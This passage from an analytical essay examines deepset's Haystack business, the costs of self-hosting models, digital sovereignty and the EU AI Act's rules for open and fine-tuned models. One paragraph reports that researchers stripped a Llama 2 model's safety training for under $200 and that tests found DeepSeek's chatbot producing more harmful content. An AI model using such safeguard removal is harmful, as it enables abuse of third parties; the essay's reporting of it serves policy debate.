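If a model runs in an American provider's regional cloud, American authorities can order the provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. The EU's plans for "sovereign" clouds may do little to change this, since they leave room for American companies, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*. This argument is weaker when the model runs on a disconnected machine on the customer's own premises. The customer still depends on the supplier for updates, prices and licence renewal, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded under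 a permanent licence.

Rusic made this second point in *AI is no longer borderless*, an article from May 2026. He cited the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a reason not to rely on a single provider, and he advised companies to keep retrieval, models and safety checks separate so they can replace each one. He also mentioned Microsoft's new disconnected cloud as a sign that customers want control, though it is equally a sign that the large suppliers have noticed this demand.

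### The cost of running a model

The $300 to $400 that Pietsch quoted is a one-off cost. A company that runs its own model also pays for the machines every hour, however little it uses them. If it rents a server with eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, it pays $20 an hour, or $14,400 for a 30-day month. If an outside provider charges $3 per million tokens, the same money buys 4.8 billion tokens. If each question and its passages take 5,000 tokens, the server is cheaper only above 960,000 questions a month, or 32,000 a day. This calculation excludes the wages of the engineers who maintain the server.

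Some companies are well past that point. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Turing Post that Pinterest had reported saving $10 million by moving to open models. Activant Capital compares the choice to operating systems. Someone who buys a Windows PC barely notices the price of the system, but a company with a data centre full of servers saves a great deal by using a free one, even if it costs more to set up. A publisher that handles a few thousand questions a day is much more like the PC buyer. It may still want its own server for secrecy, but it should expect to pay extra for it.

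Pietsch did not mention these running costs to Governor, but he acknowledged the burden in *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*. He listed scaling GPUs efficiently among the tasks that deepset's paid platform handles for customers.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Another objection concerns harm to other people. A provider can block an abusive customer or correct a closed model, but once weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and change it. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung listed code for cyberattacks and images of child abuse among the possible harms, and cited tests by the security firm Enkrypt AI in which DeepSeek's chatbot produced markedly more harmful content than ChatGPT. Cheap fine-tuning increases the risk. In October 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

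Defenders of open models reply that it would be more dangerous for a few companies to control closed AI, and that outsiders can examine and test a model properly only if they have its weights. Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends a great deal on the model. deepset's own German BERT has been public since 2019, and it is hard to see how anyone could do enough harm with it to justify withholding it. There is a stronger case for withholding a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

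Pietsch did not raise misuse in the conversation, and his argument does not really depend on how serious that risk is. His reasoning makes a stronger case for local models than for open ones, because banks need a model that runs on their premises, and a developer could supply the weights under contract to vetted customers without releasing them publicly.

### deepset's interest

The forecast also suited deepset, because Haystack's replaceable components are worth more to a customer who uses several models. In a post on the sponsored conversation, Governor wrote of Amazon's cloud business, "Multi sounds good when you're not the market leader," and the remark fits deepset as well.

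deepset earns its money from a paid platform, while Haystack is free. Pietsch has compared the pair to Spark, a free data-processing engine, and Databricks, the company that sells a platform around it. In his account, developers rarely have the authority to buy the platform, but the managers who do will ask them whether they trust the company, and developers who have used Haystack tend to say yes. Before settling on this model, he and his colleagues sought advice from founders of other companies built on open-source software, including Elastic and the web-server company NGINX.

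SiliconANGLE's *Deepset nabs $30M to speed up natural language processing projects* (2023) described the platform, then called deepset Cloud, as partly based on Haystack. It is now called the Haystack Enterprise Platform, and AI Engineer's *deepset GmbH* lists visual development tools, access controls and monitoring among the features it adds. A customer who adopts these features to avoid depending on one model supplier will depend to some extent on deepset, though the free Haystack framework makes leaving easier.

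Since 2025 the company has increasingly sold this independence as "sovereign AI". In a September 2026 announcement with the IT firm Materna, deepset (2026) defined the term as keeping sensitive information under control, tracing results to their sources and fitting applications into an organisation's existing rules. It also said that the Germany Stack, the federal government's planned set of shared technologies for public administration, names Haystack as its standard for AI orchestration, the software that coordinates models, tools and data. In the May article, Rusic wrote that companies gain their independence through this orchestration layer, which is deepset's own product.

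deepset's customers are now often public bodies. The company announced in October 2026 that its platform was available on STACKIT, a German cloud, and that it was working with secunet and Red Hat on a service for classified information. In November it reported that a pilot in the district of Borken had cut the time for an entire application process by about 20%.

These are statements by the company and by Rusic. Pietsch was scheduled to give a fifteen-minute keynote, "The AI Cocktail", at AI_dev Europe (2025) in Amsterdam on 28 August. The programme has no abstract for it, and it is unclear from the title whether he meant a mixture of models.

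This independence is limited, because a ministry can replace the model in a Haystack pipeline fairly easily but would find it much harder to replace the chips. The service for classified information uses NVIDIA technology, and so does the design for disconnected AI agents that deepset presented in October 2026. That month the German government announced its own cooperation with NVIDIA. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) called the cooperation sensible but no substitute for European sovereignty in hardware and software.

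## The EU AI Act, open models and European startups

Pietsch discussed the AI Act in an interview with Deutschlandfunk, a German public radio broadcaster. deepset's announcement, *The European AI Act* (2025), is dated 6 February, four days after the first of the Act's rules took effect. It describes the interview as being about what the Act means for European AI companies but doesn't report what Pietsch said, and no recording or transcript appears to be available online. It is therefore unknown whether he welcomed the Act, opposed it or wanted parts of it changed. deepset's interests are a poor guide to his view, because the Act creates extra work for such a company but may also bring it customers. The legal text and the European Commission's guidelines show what such a company has to do.

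### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which it sorts by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Act allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. Annex III lists some of these, including sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Others involve AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as the software in a surgical robot.

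Below that level, providers' main duties are to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark text or images their systems generate as artificial. A tool that answers tenants' questions for the legal publisher would normally fall into this category. The Act does not regulate most other software.

A language model can be used in systems at any of these levels, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act makes an exception for open models. To qualify, the European Commission's *Article 53* says, a model must have a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and its weights and information on its architecture and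 use must be public.

| Duty of the model's provider | Closed or paid-for model | Free model under an open licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
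| Risk evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

A developer can keep its training data secret, publish a summary, and still qualify for the Act's exception for open models, though many advocates of open-source AI would dispute that such a model is open. The licence matters more than the data. Meta's Llama 2 licence includes a special condition for very large companies, which probably disqualifies the model even though the condition affects almost nobody.

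CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* points out that charging money also ends the exception. Under Recital 103, which explains how to read the Act's rules, developers also lose the exception if they earn money from technical support or from a software platform related to the open component. Just putting a model in a public repository like Hugging Face does not count as earning money from it.

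Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25, so making its weights public does not exempt Meta from any obligation in the table. DeepSeek-V3 appears to fall below the threshold, since it uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which suggests roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

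The EU changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; the Commission can fine model providers |
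| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
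| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

### German BERT and the threshold

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number that a small company could check its own model against. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training dataset.

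The draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smaller ones among its examples, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research. Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count even at 10^24 operations, because its abilities are too narrow.

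deepset published no such figure for German BERT, but its training details allow an estimate. The usual formula is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its guess and about four when the program works out how to adjust it. The 810,000 steps on batches of 1,024 short passages come to about 106 billion tokens. The 30,000 steps on long passages add about 16 billion if those batches were equally large. So the total is

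6 × 110 million × 122 billion ≈ 8 × 10^19

A cloud TPU v2 can perform at most 180 trillion operations a second, so nine days of training cannot have taken more than 1.4 × 10^20 operations. The first estimate would mean the processor ran at a little over half its maximum speed, which is high but possible.

German BERT's training compute was thus about 1/1,200 of the threshold, and the model doesn't generate text anyway. Even a model the size of GELECTRA large (335 million parameters) would have to process about 50 trillion tokens to reach 10^23. The Act's model rules would hardly have affected the models deepset became known for.

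### Fine-tuning someone else's model

deepset now offers custom models as well. In October 2026 it announced a service for government, defence and industry, and such work could involve changing a model that another company trained. (The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.) A company that modifies a model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original, although Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission will judge each case separately.

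Take Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

original training ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23
one third = 2.4 × 10^23

Suppose deepset fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times:

fine-tuning ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 30 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^18

That is about 1/170,000 of the limit. A modern GPU running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in an hour, for about $2.50 at the rental price used earlier. Reaching the limit would take 5 trillion tokens and cost over $400,000.

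The limit can be much lower if the original developer has not disclosed how much computing it used. Fixed limits then apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them as a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The limit for ordinary models is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or some $58,000 of GPU time. Chan and colleagues had 160 GB of German text for GBERT, perhaps 40 billion tokens. Training an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on that text twice would just about reach the limit. Few companies do this, but a startup that wants to improve a foreign model's German might.

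Even a company that crosses the threshold and becomes a provider only has to document its own changes, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If it releases the modified model free under an open licence, the documentation duties no longer apply. The full set of duties applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Publishing a framework and supplying a system

Haystack contains no trained language model and does not become an AI system until a developer builds something with it, so publishing it does not make deepset a provider of a model or an AI system. But a company that supplies tools for someone else's high-risk system can be required to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus allows fines for breaches of this duty.

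The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, which should apply when a developer simply downloads Haystack. That reasoning does not extend to deepset's platform, because customers pay for it. Recital 103 leaves some doubt even about the free version, because deepset earns money from a related platform. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, and it would be odd to treat a free download as a paid product, but a cautious lawyer would probably want the point settled.

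deepset has most to do when it supplies a complete system under its own name. Imagine that it builds a system for a local authority that handles applications for housing benefit. If the system recommends who should receive the money, it is almost certainly high-risk, as access to essential public services is on the Annex III list. If it only checks that applicants have filled in every field, deepset could conclude that it poses no significant risk. It would have to record its reasoning and register the system.

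For the high-risk version, deepset would need a risk management process, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, a way for staff to oversee the system, and tests of accuracy and security. It would also need a quality management system and a formal assessment that the system meets the requirements. Some existing Haystack features would help, such as logs that can show which documents an answer came from and a hook that can make the agent wait for an official's approval. Neither would show that the system treats applicants fairly, so deepset would have to test that separately.

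If the authority bought a general document-search system from deepset and turned it into one that assesses benefit claims, the authority would replace deepset as the provider. Under the amended Act, deepset would then have to hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That protects a small supplier, but an authority that overlooks this statement could be responsible for a system it cannot properly document.

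A small company that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €300,000. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts, and the Act makes no exception for small companies, so the same firm could in theory be fined €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which makes such a penalty unlikely. Still, the possibility makes the one-third test more important to a small company than the modest paperwork alone would.

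### What startups pay and what they get

Critics of the Act worry most about the fixed costs of high-risk systems. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. deepset has raised enough to afford that, but it might take most of the money that three founders have after their first small investment.

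The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies simplify their technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies run a simplified quality management system, an option previously open only to the very smallest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems a little harsh on the quality-management change, which reduces one of the largest fixed costs, but the Omnibus leaves most of the underlying requirements in place.

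Defenders of the Act can reply that most startups will never build a high-risk system. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the German parliament, Geuter expected little effect on Europe's competitiveness because companies outside the high-risk fields would face no significant burden. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* partly supports this. The institute found that transparency duties are the main rules for AI startups because many of them build on general-purpose models. It also found that the burden falls disproportionately on certain industries, so a startup that sells recruitment software can face a heavy burden even if the average is low.

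The institute found no sign yet that compliance costs affect startups' funding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027 and investors have had few actual compliance costs to consider. Folschweiller (2026) described the evidence on how founders cope as limited too, and ran workshops with seven founders from three teams. That sample is large enough to identify problems but too small to measure how common they are.

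Legal uncertainty is the better-supported complaint. Lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, for example. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The postponement gives startups more time, but teams designing products now still can't see most of the standards they will want to follow.

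The Commission has done better on models. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, promised legal certainty for everyone "from start-ups to major developers". The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission insists on judging individual cases. But ordinary fine-tuning is so far below the limit that a small company rarely needs a lawyer to determine its legal position.

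In return, startups get one set of rules for the whole EU instead of as many as 27. A German draft law from autumn 2025 named the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, as the central authority for the Act, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. Foreign competitors have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The terms are still not quite equal, because an American startup can find its first hundred customers at home and deal with the Act later, while a Berlin startup usually has to deal with it from its first customer.

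Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* takes a position between the two camps, calling for more precise rules with clear responsibilities while stressing that simplification does not mean deregulation. This fits the evidence on standards, where uncertainty about the requirements hurts startups more than the requirements themselves. More precise rules would help less if a company already understands them but cannot pay for compliance.

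Supporters also expect the Act to increase trust in European products. This is plausible for cautious buyers like banks and ministries, but there is little evidence so far that compliance helps companies win orders. A more tangible benefit is that large model providers must now inform companies building on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. A startup using a closed model could hardly have negotiated a right to this information alone.

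A startup that builds on an open model may have no right to this documentation, because the Act exempts the model's developer from providing it. Many developers publish detailed papers anyway, but they can stop. A startup with a high-risk system might still be entitled to a written agreement with the developer, because the Act's exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. However, a Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to sign one with everyone who downloads its weights.

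The EU AI Act complicates the case for replaceable models. A company can switch the model in a Haystack pipeline in an afternoon, but in a high-risk system it would have to repeat its tests and update its documentation. If the switch counts as a substantial modification, the system would also need a new formal assessment.
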